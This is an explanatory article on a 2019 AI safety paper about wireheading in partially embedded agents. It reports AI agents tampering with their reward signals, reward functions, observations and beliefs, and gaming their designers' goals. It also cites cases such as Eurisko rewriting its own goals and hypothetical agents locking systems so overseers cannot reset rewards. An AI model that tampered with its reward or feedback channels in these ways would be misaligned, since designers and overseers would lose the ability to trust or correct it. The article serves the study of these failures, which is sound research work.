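# Sayan Sarkar and the 2019 Paper on Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents

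## Who is Sayan Sarkar, and what problem does the 2019 paper address?

*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019) is a short research paper on AI safety by Arushi Majha, Sayan Sarkar and Davide Zagami, who contributed equally. It concerns artificial agents that learn by collecting rewards. The authors argue that an agent with access to its own internal parts has an incentive to corrupt them, because it can then get the maximal reward without achieving what its designer wanted. They call this wireheading, list six ways it can happen, test four of them in small simulated worlds and propose a formal definition of agents vulnerable to it.

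### Sarkar's documented work

Sarkar's public record in the field consists of two group projects, both from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which aspiring researchers form small teams to work on a narrow question. In 2018 and 2019, a camp involved some weeks of online preparation followed by about ten days in person. Teams aimed to produce a paper, a long blog post or a code repository. AI Safety Camp reports that the second camp brought 27 participants in ten teams to Louti, near Prague, in October 2018, and that the third brought 28 participants in nine teams to Spain from 26 April to 5 May 2019. The 2026 edition, described in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, is a three-month remote programme.

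At the second camp, Sarkar worked with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Anton Osika, Johannes Heidecke and Max Daniel on IRL Benchmark, a software library for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the inverse problem as watching an agent's behaviour and extracting the reward function behind it. The library lets researchers run different IRL algorithms on the same tests. Garriga-Alonso, Osika and colleagues list four algorithms in *irl-benchmark*: maximum entropy IRL, maximum causal entropy IRL and two versions of apprenticeship learning. Both test environments are versions of FrozenLake, a small grid that an agent has to cross without falling through holes in the ice.

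The algorithm receives recordings of an expert's moves but not the environment's true reward, and it returns its best estimate of the reward function together with an agent trained on that estimate. IRL Benchmark's guide *Extending the benchmark* includes a software wrapper meant to stop the true reward from accidentally leaking to the algorithm. The team wanted to make research in the area reproducible. In the documentation, they complained that published work often lacks the expert demonstrations behind it and that no one was sure what the state of the art was. They hoped to set a standard, but several sections of the documentation are still marked as to-do, so the library looks usable but unfinished.

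The wireheading paper came out of the third AI Safety Camp, which lists Majha, Zagami and Sarkar as its "Embedded agents" team. Sarkar was then at the Indian Institute of Science Education and Research (IISER) in Pune. The authors write that they did the major work at the camp in Avila, Spain, though the camp's own figures give the location as Madrid. Sarkar posted the preprint on 21 June 2019, less than seven weeks after the camp ended. It was accepted by the AI safety workshop at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, which was held in Macao on 11 and 12 August. The dblp bibliography lists it under *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* as one of seven poster papers. A paper on detecting corrupted rewards, by a team from the second camp, was included in one of the talk sessions.

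According to the acknowledgements, Tom Everitt and Vanessa Kosoy gave feedback on the topic proposal, Tomáš Gavenčiak discussed the project with the team throughout, and Mikhail Yagudin commented. Everitt is the most notable of the four because he had already co-written a paper on how to avoid wireheading.

Sarkar has no known essay, interview or talk on AI risk. The 2019 paper has three equal authors, and there is no way to tell which ideas came from whom, so its claims are poor evidence of what Sarkar personally thinks about the dangers of AI.

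### Rewards, and two ways they go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent takes an action, the world changes, partly in response, and the agent receives an observation and a number called a reward. For a cleaning robot, the action might be to drive forward, the observation a camera image, and the reward one point for every patch of floor it has cleaned. The number received at each step is the reward signal. The rule that produces it is the reward function, which the designer chooses in the hope that high totals will go with clean floors. The agent looks for whatever behaviour makes the total large, so clean floors affect its choices only through the points.

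The idea that an animal might seek reward directly, bypassing what the reward normally stands for, goes back to an accident in a rat laboratory. James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, was studying how electrical stimulation deep in the brain affects behaviour. In one rat, the electrode missed its target. Thompson (1999) recounts in *James Olds* that this rat kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds and his colleague Peter Milner published the effect as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). A rat given a lever that stimulated its own brain pressed it about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. In another test, a rat that had gone 24 hours without food learned to run to a point halfway to some mash, where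 it received the stimulation. It stopped there every time and never went on to the food.

The word "wireheading" came later, from the science fiction writer Larry Niven, whose characters become addicted to a current fed into the brain. AI researchers borrowed it because of the close parallel with the rats, which normally get their reward through food but could get it from the wire without food. The rats did not install their own electrodes, but the worry about artificial agents is that a capable one would find or build the wire without help.

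Researchers define wireheading differently. Everitt and Hutter (2016) used the word for an agent that shortcuts its reward sensor to get maximum reward. The later forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for direct tampering with the reward signal, and has other names for fooling the sensors or rewriting the reward function. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply it to language models that grade their own work and could raise their grades by manipulating the measurement instead of doing the task. Majha and colleagues use a broad definition, in which an agent wireheads when it corrupts any part of its own internal structure to get maximal reward while failing the designer's goal. The part may be its reward function, its senses or its beliefs.

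They contrast this with specification gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function's design without tampering with the reward process. The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and repeatedly caught fire, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later attributed this to a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a task easier to learn, which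 made circling the best strategy.

In that story, the game counted the targets correctly and the agent received exactly the points its designers had said it should. If the agent had instead changed the score stored in the computer's memory to an enormous number, that would have been wireheading. A designer can try to fix specification gaming by writing a reward function that captures the task more faithfully, but even a perfect reward function would not stop an agent that can overwrite it. Majha and colleagues conjecture that all misalignment, meaning conflict between the agent's goals and the designer's, is either wireheading or specification gaming.

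### AIXI and the agent inside its world

To study wireheading formally the authors needed a precise model of an agent that lacks the problem. They started from AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learning agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI does not know which world it is in. It therefore considers every computable environment, that is, every world whose behaviour some computer program could reproduce. It discards the programs that disagree with what it has seen so far and gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In Hutter's form, leaving out a constant that does not affect the choice of action, the value AIXI assigns to its situation at step $t$ is

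$$V_t=\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_t+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}r_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the world, $U$ is an idealised computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program one bit longer counts half as much. The last sum includes only programs that would output exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ under consideration, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until step $m$, where planning stops. The alternating signs on the left mean that at every future step the agent will choose the best action (the max) after averaging over all the observations and rewards it might receive (the sum).

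AIXI is uncomputable, since it would have to run every possible program, but it is useful as a reference point. In the formula, rewards come from $q$, the world outside. The formula leaves out a possibility that matters for wireheading, which is that AIXI's actions could alter its own memory, sensors or reasoning.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic and explain them with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She has no fixed screen or controller. She is smaller than the world she is trying to understand, so she cannot store an accurate model of all of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around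 her, so she can change herself, for better or worse. AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. Any real robot or program is in Emmy's position, because its memory chips and sensors are physical objects that its own actions might affect.

In the same article, Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a button whenever AIXI does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want, and they call this wireheading too. But the button is in the outside world, and AIXI can seize it without changing any part of itself. Majha and colleagues define wireheading in a way that excludes agents that act only on the state of the outside world, so by their definition AIXI never wireheads. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also shows how much depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent, which is hard to decide when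 a button is wired to the reward channel.

No full theory of agents like Emmy exists; the 2019 authors write that one "has so far proven elusive". They therefore settled for partial embedding, which keeps AIXI's way of learning and planning but lets the agent's actions reach one or more of its own components. An agent counts as partially embedded if its actions can directly affect anything besides the state of the outside world. This approach sets aside most of what makes Emmy difficult to model, such as being smaller than her environment. But it gives the authors a series of agents that differ from AIXI in known ways, so when one behaves differently, they can identify which connection caused it.

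### How to read a causal graph

The authors describe these connections with causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow means that the first variable directly influences the second. The cleaning robot needs only three nodes:

action → state → reward

The robot's action changes the state of the floor, and the state of the floor determines the reward. No arrow runs from action to reward because the robot can influence its reward only through the floor. If the floor were held at a given level of dirt, the reward would stay the same whatever the robot did.

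The first graph describes a dualistic agent. Adding a second arrow, straight from action to reward, makes it describe a partially embedded agent. The arrow might represent a command that lets the robot write any number into the memory cell that stores its reward. The robot's action can then change the reward even if the floor stays the same, so the robot can get the maximum reward in a filthy room.

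The graphs in the paper have more nodes because a real agent does not see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation and may form a belief from it, and its reward may depend on either. Every extra node, and every rule that connects two nodes, is another possible target for the agent's actions. The six routes are arrows from the agent's actions to six of these targets.

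## In what ways can a partially embedded agent wirehead?

In the causal graphs of Majha and colleagues, adding one arrow from the agent's action $a_t$ to any node other than the environment's state $s_t$ makes a dualistic agent partially embedded. They write $\Pi_D(q)$ for the dualistic agent's set of policies (rules for choosing actions) in the environment that program $q$ specifies, and $\Pi_P(q)$ for the partially embedded agent's set.

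The distinction depends only on what the agent can reach, but the taxonomy also relies on the rule that a component is worth corrupting only if a causal path leads from it to the reward. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) proved a formal version of this rule for problems with a single decision in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They showed that an incentive to control a node is possible exactly when a directed path runs from the node to a reward after the links that bring the agent useless information are removed.

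An arrow from a variable into the reward shows only that a motive to influence the variable is possible, since the variable may make no difference to the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) therefore caution in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out a motive but can never prove that one exists. They add that if every path from a node to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that node is to make it more informative.

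A cleaning robot can illustrate all six routes, with numbers that are purely illustrative. The floor has ten patches, $d$ of them are dirty, and the reward is one minus the dirty share:

$$r = 1-\frac{d}{10}$$

Five patches are dirty, so the robot gets 0.5. Its designer wants it to clean those five patches and earn 1. Each wireheading route earns the robot 1 while $d$, the number of dirty patches, stays at 5.

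### Route 1: the reward signal

The simplest graph embeds only the percept, which is the observation and the reward signal that the agent receives at one step. The structural equations show how each node depends on the nodes before it:

$$s_t=f_s(s_{t-1},a_t),\qquad (o_t,r_t)=f_e(s_t),\qquad a_t=f_a(\pi_t,ae_{<t})$$

In the designer's intended system, the new state $s_t$ depends on the previous state and the agent's action, and the observation $o_t$ and reward signal $r_t$ depend on the state. The agent picks its action using its policy $\pi_t$ and everything it has done and received so far, written $ae_{<t}$. The graph also has two unintended arrows, from the action directly to $r_t$ and $o_t$, which the equations leave out.

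Route 1 is the arrow to $r_t$. The robot finds the memory cell that holds 0.5 and writes 1 into it. The authors rely on Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) for the claim that a capable agent would do this. That paper's example is a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one makes its sensors report the maximum whatever happens on the board.

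The robot gains nothing by using the arrow to $o_t$ to falsify its observations, because its reward depends on the floor itself. Doctoring the camera image leaves the reward at 0.5. Majha and colleagues conclude that the agent "doesn't care about influencing observations", which is slightly too strong. The robot uses its observations to choose its next action, so it has a reason to wipe its lens and see the dirt better.

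### Route 2: the reward function

In the second graph, a human $H$ writes two rules before the agent starts. The reward function $R_0$ turns each state into a number, and the observation function $O_0$ turns each state into a probability distribution over observations, which allows for a noisy camera. Both rules sit inside the agent, where they can change:

$$R_t=f_R(R_{t-1},s_t,a_t),\qquad O_t=f_O(O_{t-1},s_t,a_t),\qquad o_t=f_o(s_t,O_t,a_t)$$

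Capital letters stand for rules and small letters for what the rules produce at one step. Normally $R_t$ is the same as $R_{t-1}$, but because $a_t$ appears in the bracket, the agent's action can rewrite the rule. On route 2, the agent makes every state map to the highest possible reward. The robot replaces $1-d/10$ with the constant 1. One edit to the reward function can last. On route 1, the robot may have to overwrite the reward signal repeatedly, because each overwrite affects only the current step.

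Something close to route 2 has happened in a real program. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* describes Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by changing its own heuristics and goals. Lenat would leave it running overnight and often find it doing nothing in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement to value avoiding errors as highly as making new discoveries, and it stopped working because that was the easiest way to avoid errors.

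The agent can rewrite its observation function in this graph too, but it again gains nothing, because no path leads from $O_t$ to $r_t$. The paper's equation for the reward signal, $r_t=f_r(ao_{1:t},R_t,s_t)$, conflicts with this. It includes $ao_{1:t}$, the history of actions and observations, which amounts to an arrow from observation to reward, and the argument only works without that arrow. The equation also ends with the distribution for observations where the reward function should be. Both look like slips. Since $R_t$ takes a state as its input, the version that fits the graph is $r_t=R_t(s_t)$.

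### Routes 3 and 4: the observation signal and the observation function

The robot cannot count dirty patches without a camera or some other sensor, so the third graph makes the reward depend on the observation:

$$o_t\sim O_t(o_t\mid s_t),\qquad r_t=R_t(o_t)$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the observation is a random draw from the distribution that $O_t$ gives for the current state. In the general version, $R$ takes the whole history of actions and observations as input. In both versions, the observation affects the reward, so two alterations that were useless before can now increase it.

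On route 3, the agent replaces the observation signal with $o_{\max}$, the observation that scores highest. The robot overwrites each incoming image with a stored picture of ten clean patches. The reward function is intact and correctly computes $1-0/10=1$ from the false picture. On route 4, the agent corrupts the observation function so that $O_t(s)=o_{\max}$ for every state $s$. The robot edits its image-processing code to label every patch clean. The camera data still pass through the usual channel, but the resulting observations are wrong.

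Both routes have a drawback that the first two lack, because a robot that fakes its own images can no longer see its surroundings. Everitt and colleagues note that this somewhat weakens the motive to fake them when the agent and the reward function share one observation, since the agent may need the information.

The boundary between the observation and the outside world is also unclear. Suppose the robot tapes a photograph of a clean floor over its lens. Majha and colleagues loosely treat observations as the part of the world that directly affects the sensors, so the photograph would probably be an attack on the observation. But the photograph could equally count as part of the outside world. The robot would then have changed only the state, which the paper does not count as wireheading. AIXI's reward button raised the same boundary problem.

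### Routes 5 and 6: the belief and the belief update function

A robot that loses points for seeing dirt can also close its eyes. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed to prevent this by computing the score from a model of the world. The agent learns this model from its actions and observations, and the utility function (which plays the part of the reward function) scores the states the model describes.

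Hibbard made the case with two small examples. In one, a true-or-false variable is set at random every fourth step and stays the same in between. The agent earns 1 whenever its action matches the variable's next value. If it keeps watching, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average reward of 0.875. It can also write its own observations, but then it loses track of the variable and averages only 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone. The argument requires some randomness in the world because, as Hibbard points out, an agent that had learned a fully predictable world would no longer need to observe it.

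The cleaning robot could use the same idea. Let $p_i$ be its probability that patch $i$ is dirty, and let the reward be $1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_i p_i$. If the robot is certain that five patches are dirty and the other five are clean, the reward is 0.5. Closing its eyes doesn't change these probabilities, because not seeing dirt with its eyes closed is no evidence that the dirt is gone.

The fourth graph adds the belief and the rule that produces it:

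$$B_t=f_B(B_{t-1},s_t,a_t),\qquad b_t\sim B_t(s_t\mid ao_{1:t}),\qquad r_t=R_t(b_t)$$

Here $b_t$ is the agent's belief, a probability distribution over states of the world, and $B_t$ is the belief update function, which turns the history of actions and observations into that belief. An ideal agent would use Bayes' rule, but a real one would usually have to approximate it because the exact calculation is rarely feasible.

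In route 5, the agent directly replaces its belief with $b_{\max}$, the belief with the highest reward. The robot sets all ten probabilities to 0 and receives a reward of 1. If it updates its beliefs step by step with Bayes' rule, the edit is permanent, because no later evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. If it recomputes its belief from the full history each time, it has to repeat the edit. In route 6, the agent replaces the update subroutine with one that returns $b_{\max}$ whatever the evidence.

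Majha and colleagues do not claim to know whether an agent that updates perfectly would tamper with its own beliefs. Bayes' rule is a principled way of forming beliefs and seems to leave no room for the agent's actions to distort them. But a sophisticated agent could still find and overwrite a belief stored in its memory, because Bayes' rule only determines which belief follows from the evidence and does not protect the memory that holds it.

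No action in Hibbard's examples writes to the agent's belief, so they do not settle the matter. Hibbard proved that an agent will not choose to rewrite its utility function, but the proof assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program, and the framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation. Routes 5 and 6 arise when those assumptions fail.

Whether the robot would edit its belief depends on how it scores the plan to do so. If it predicts the number its reward function will produce after the edit, the plan is worth 1. If it uses its present beliefs to predict how dirty the floor will be, the plan is worth 0.5 and the robot has no reason to carry it out. AIXI maximises the rewards it expects to receive, so the doubt raised in the 2019 paper seems right for agents like it. Hibbard's agent is closer to the second method, which Everitt and colleagues later turned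 into a design for belief-based rewards. Everitt and Hutter had already accepted Hibbard's argument in 2016, because no reward signal appears in what such an agent maximises.

### Reading the reward from a separate sensor

A designer might try to avoid several of these problems by fixing a camera to the ceiling and wiring it directly to the reward function. The table shows which changes would raise the robot's reward from 0.5 to 1, depending on where the reward function gets its information.

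| What the robot alters | True floor | Robot's observation | Robot's belief | Ceiling camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1: reward signal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route 2: reward function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route 3: its own observation signal | No | Yes | Only if the false image fools the belief update | No |
| Route 4: its own observation function | No | Yes | Only if the false images fool the belief update | No |
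| Route 5: its belief | No | No | Yes | No |
| Route 6: its belief update function | No | No | Yes | No |

The entries for routes 3 and 4 under "Robot's belief" are conditional because the history behind the belief includes the robot's own actions. A good update function could account for the fact that the robot had just tampered with its camera.

With the ceiling camera, routes 3 to 6 no longer increase the robot's reward, but the camera also has a signal and an observation function. If the robot can reach them, it can give the reward function false input and still see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues conclude that separate observations strengthen the net incentive to tamper with the reward function's input. The ceiling camera therefore helps only if the robot can't reach it.

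### What was inherited and what was new

Much of this scheme comes from Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (2018). They draw the agent and its parts as a causal graph and ask whether the agent could modify each rule and signal. In their model of a preprogrammed reward function, the agent could modify the reward signal, the reward function and the observation. In one of their hypothetical cases, an automated system administrator notices that a variable in the computer's memory moves in step with its reward. It raises the variable, then encrypts the whole system so that nobody can lower it. In another, a surveillance agent that is rewarded for less crime short-circuits its cameras.

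The 2019 paper gives the observation signal and the observation function separate routes, whereas the main graph of the 2018 report has a single arrow for both. The full graph in the report's appendix already separates them, and the 2019 equations for the second graph follow the appendix closely. In the 2018 model the reward does depend on the history of actions and observations, which probably explains how that history got into the wrong equation. The appendix also includes corruption of the value function, the rule the agent uses to compare plans. The 2019 paper's six routes leave this out, so they are not a complete list of what an agent might corrupt in itself.

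The two belief routes are the clearer addition. The 2018 agents have beliefs, but no belief node is an input to their reward. Yampolskiy had remarked in passing that a machine could modify its sensors, its memory or its model of the world. Majha and colleagues put the idea in a causal graph, which shows what would make such a change rewarding for the agent.

Routes 3 and 4 have a precursor in the "delusion box" from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box is a function $d:O\to O$ that changes observations before they reach the agent. The agent writes the program for $d$ as part of its action. Ring and Orseau argue that a reinforcement learning agent will use the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. For an agent that expects an average reward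 of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

In their set-up, the reward is part of the observation, so this agent can set its reward to 1 and leave the rest of the observation unchanged, which is closer to route 1. Their goal-seeking agent fits routes 3 and 4 better. Its utility depends only on its observations, so it has to replace them with a sequence that looks like success, and it can then no longer see its real environment.

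### Limits the authors set

In the 2019 graphs, the human writes the rules once and has no further role. The authors deliberately left out designs in which a person keeps correcting the reward function. Those designs give the agent other targets, which Everitt and Hutter say include the human, the human's observations and the feedback data. They imagine a city-management system that learns it can submit approvals of its own actions through the citizens' web form, a case that none of the six routes covers.

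The authors also assume objective action and observation channels, as the 2018 report does. This means the designer and the agent must agree on what counts as an action or an observation. If the cleaning robot could detect grit from the sound of its brushes, but its designer had modelled only the camera, the graph would be missing an observation node and its arrows.

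## Do the paper's experiments and definitions support its claims?

The causal graphs show where a motive to wirehead is possible. To see whether an agent would act on it, Majha and colleagues used AIXIjs, a free JavaScript program that runs small simulated worlds in a web browser. The program comes from Aslanides's master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016), and replaces the two parts of AIXI that no computer can run. The agent considers a short list of possible worlds instead of every computable environment. It also plans with Monte Carlo tree search instead of working through every possible future. The search plays out a limited number of simulated futures and concentrates on the opening actions that have gone well so far. Each simulated future stops after a fixed number of steps, called the planning horizon. Aslanides typically used 600 simulated futures and a horizon of 6.

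Each world is a grid of tiles, from 7 by 7 to 20 by 20 in the 2019 experiments. The agent loses a little reward for each step and more for bumping into a wall. A dispenser somewhere on the grid often gives a large reward when the agent stands on it. In Aslanides's standard set-up, the agent loses 1 per step and the dispenser gives 100 with probability 0.75. The agent knows the layout from the start, except for the dispenser's position, so it normally spends its time searching for the dispenser.

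The agent can wirehead by stepping on a blue tile. In Aslanides's original demo, this replaces every later reward signal with the largest integer that JavaScript can safely store, $2^{53}-1$, or about $9\times10^{15}$. The agent explores normally until the tile comes within its horizon. Then it stops searching, goes straight to the tile and does nothing useful afterwards, because every action now gives the maximum reward.

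That demo covers route 1. Majha and colleagues reused it and added blue tiles for route 2 (the reward function), route 3 (the observation signal) and route 4 (the observation function). The tiles for routes 3 and 4 make the agent see reward dispensers wherever it goes. Agents wireheaded in all four simulations. Those with little computing power sometimes failed to, but Majha and colleagues report that agents with a long enough horizon did so consistently.

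### Why the horizon matters

Suppose the blue tile is four steps away and a dispenser, whose position the agent already knows, is two steps away. For simplicity, assume that the dispenser gives a reward of 100 every time, all other steps give −1, and both tiles start giving rewards when the agent arrives.

| Planning horizon | Value of going to the dispenser | Value of going to the blue tile |
|---|---|---|
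| 3 steps | −1 + 100 + 100 = 199 | −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 |
| 6 steps | −1 + 5 × 100 = 499 | −3 + 3 × (9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The agent's preference flips when the horizon reaches 4. With a horizon of 3, none of the futures it simulates is long enough to include the reward from wireheading, so it isn't resisting temptation.

Even an agent with a long horizon can miss the tile. It has five actions at each step (four directions and standing still), so there are 625 possible sequences of four actions. If the tile is four steps away in a straight line, only one of these sequences reaches it, and 600 random simulations would have about a 62 percent chance of including that sequence. Tree search does better than chance, but Aslanides found that accurate planning over a long horizon takes exponentially more simulations, and that lengthening the horizon alone usually changes little. It probably does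 matter for the blue tile, because the reward is so large that one simulation that reaches the tile outweighs all the others.

The agent heads for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model of the world must already include the tile's effect. The experiments therefore test whether a planner will use an opportunity it knows about, not whether an agent would find a weakness in its own machinery, which is the harder step for any real system.

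### What the experiments leave out

The paper gives no run counts or success rates and doesn't say how long the horizon needed to be. Its evidence is pictures of individual runs. Aslanides averaged 50 runs per agent for most of his own comparisons, so the software could have produced proper statistics. The paper also doesn't test routes 5 and 6, which is a pity because the authors were unsure about the belief routes.

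In Aslanides's grids, an observation is four bits indicating which neighbouring tiles are walls, and a dispenser looks like an empty tile until it dispenses a reward. Majha and colleagues must have changed this for routes 3 and 4 to make the reward depend on what the agent sees, but they don't explain how.

The graphs also make negative predictions that would have been worth testing. For example, if the reward depends on the true state of the world, the agent should have no reason to visit a tile that only falsifies its observations. The authors report no such test. In all four simulations, the graph predicts that the agent will go to the blue tile, and it does, so a graph that wrongly predicted wireheading everywhere would have passed too.

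*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reports an earlier, more careful experiment on the same platform. The grid has one corrupt tile, where the agent observes a reward of 1 but the true reward is 0. Goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9. The researchers ran each agent 100 times for a million steps and recorded both observed and true reward. With one goal tile, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged an observed reward of 0.923 and a true reward of less than 0.01. Majha and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the original AIXIjs demo was the only earlier experimental test of predictions about wireheading. They seem to have missed the 2017 experiment, unless they considered a corrupt tile a different problem.

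### Is the blue tile part of the agent?

The main objection to the experiments is that the planner treats the blue tile like any other square. If the tile were a door to a second room with the same floor plan, where every tile held an enormous pile of gold, the moves, rewards and agent's behaviour would be the same as in the route 1 demo. But nobody would call walking through that door wireheading. The result counts as wireheading only if the researcher interprets part of the grid as the inside of the agent. The code doesn't settle this, because the original blue tile replaces the environment's subroutine for generating observations and rewards.

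Everitt and colleagues later made this point about Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard models of reinforcement learning, which specify states, actions, the chances of moving between states, and rewards. They conclude that tampering with a reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". In their example, an agent collects rocks and diamonds on a grid where certain tiles set how much each is worth. Changing those tiles counts as tampering only because the researchers interpret the tiles as the reward function and assume the agent should leave them alone.

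The same difficulty came up in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues. In one of their grids, an agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and a bucket makes every tomato look watered. They asked how the agent could tell the bucket from a useful sprinkler. They classed the problem as reward gaming, but *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which uses the same grids, lists it as tampering with observations or rewards. Leike and colleagues also gave each grid a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured what the designer wanted. With a score like that, the 2019 experiments could have shown how much of the task went undone.

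The authors had a modest aim. They wanted to check the predictions of their graphs, and they acknowledge that wireheading is "almost by definition" the sensible choice for a reinforcement learner. The simulations are fine as working illustrations of routes 1 to 4. But the discussion at the end of the paper also presents them as some of the first examples of wireheading that are distinct from a badly specified reward. That claim is weaker, because only the researchers' interpretation of the grid makes them distinct.

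### Testing the formal definitions

Majha and colleagues wanted a definition of wireheading that applies to any agent in any environment. They based it on policies because they cared about what an agent does, regardless of how it represents its reward. As before, $\Pi_D(q)$ and $\Pi_P(q)$ are the policy sets of the dualistic and the partially embedded agent in environment $q$, and $\Pi(q)$ is the set of all possible policies in that environment.

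Definition 3 calls an environment non-simple if neither agent's set contains every possible policy:

$$\Pi(q)\neq\Pi_D(q)\quad\text{and}\quad\Pi(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)$$

Under Definition 4, a partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if its policy set differs from the dualistic agent's in every non-simple environment:

$$\Pi_D(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)\quad\text{for each non-simple }q$$

Under Definition 5, it is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets never have a policy in common:

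$$\Pi_D(q)\cap\Pi_P(q)=\varnothing\quad\text{for each non-simple }q$$

The authors explain that a vulnerable agent may sometimes wirehead, whereas a strongly vulnerable one always does.

We can test these definitions on a single decision by the cleaning robot. It can clean one of its five dirty patches, which raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.6, or edit its reward signal to read 1. A policy here is a choice of action, so $\Pi(q)$ contains "clean" and "edit". The dualistic robot cannot edit its reward signal.

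| How to read the policy sets | Dualistic robot | Embedded robot | Is the environment non-simple? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies the robot could follow | Clean | Clean, edit | No | The definitions ignore this case |
| Policies the robot would choose | Clean | Edit | Yes | The sets differ and don't overlap |
| Policies the robot would choose if editing cost 0.6 | Clean | Clean | Yes | The sets are the same |

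The paper's wording allows the first reading, but on that reading the definitions skip the plainest case of wireheading. The embedded robot could follow every possible policy, so its environment would be simple, and the definitions apply only to non-simple ones. If all environments were like this one, none would be non-simple. A condition on every non-simple environment would then hold automatically, and every partially embedded agent would count as strongly vulnerable.

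The second reading gives the right answer and fits the abstract, which describes vulnerable agents as ones that "choose to behave differently". The definitions should therefore specify that the sets contain only the policies an agent would choose. Even then, separating ordinary from strong vulnerability takes a third action, such as waiting. With only two actions in a non-simple environment, each robot must choose exactly one, so the sets are either identical or disjoint. If cleaning also earned 1, the dualistic robot would clean and the embedded robot would be indifferent between cleaning and editing, so the sets would differ but overlap.

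The last row of the table shows how strict the condition "for each non-simple environment" is. If editing used up battery power worth 0.6 of reward, editing would yield only 0.4, and both robots would clean. Because of that one environment, the embedded robot would not count as vulnerable, even if it wireheads everywhere else. The agents in the paper's simulations would probably not count as vulnerable either, because on a grid without a blue tile they have no reason to behave differently from a dualistic agent. Changing "each" to "some" would fit the paper's explanation better, but then almost any agent would count as vulnerable. It would be more useful to ask whether an agent is vulnerable in the environments where its designer plans to run it.

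Comparing the two agents in the same $q$ is also a problem, because $q$ already determines which rewards follow from which actions. If editing leads to a reward of 1 in $q$, AIXI would edit too. To say that the dualistic robot can't edit, one has to add a map showing which parts of the system belong to the agent. The formalism therefore has the same blue-tile problem as the simulation.

Finally, the formal definitions leave out the designer's goal, which was part of the paper's informal definition of wireheading. Suppose the embedded robot can recalibrate a blurred camera and then clean twice as fast. A dualistic robot that can't touch its camera would behave differently, and this difference would count towards vulnerability even though the floor ends up cleaner. The authors concede that they may wrongly include some desirable cases like this. They doubt that an agent would repair its own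 faulty reward function without a human involved, but they find it easier to imagine one improving its observation function. The definitions could count a difference in policy only when it leaves the designer worse off, but this would require something like Leike and colleagues' hidden score.

### A third kind of misalignment

The paper's conjecture that all misalignment is either wireheading or specification gaming has not held up well. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the best-known counterexample in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game where the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

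Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, as this one did. To find out what it was pursuing, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right, so it had apparently learned to move right. Some agents still pick up coins on the way. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 56 percent for a baseline agent, but it didn't seek the coin out.

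This case fits neither of the paper's two categories. The agent didn't wirehead, because it changed nothing in its reward process. It also didn't exploit a flaw in the reward function, which correctly rewarded only coins. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, whereas theirs scored poorly.

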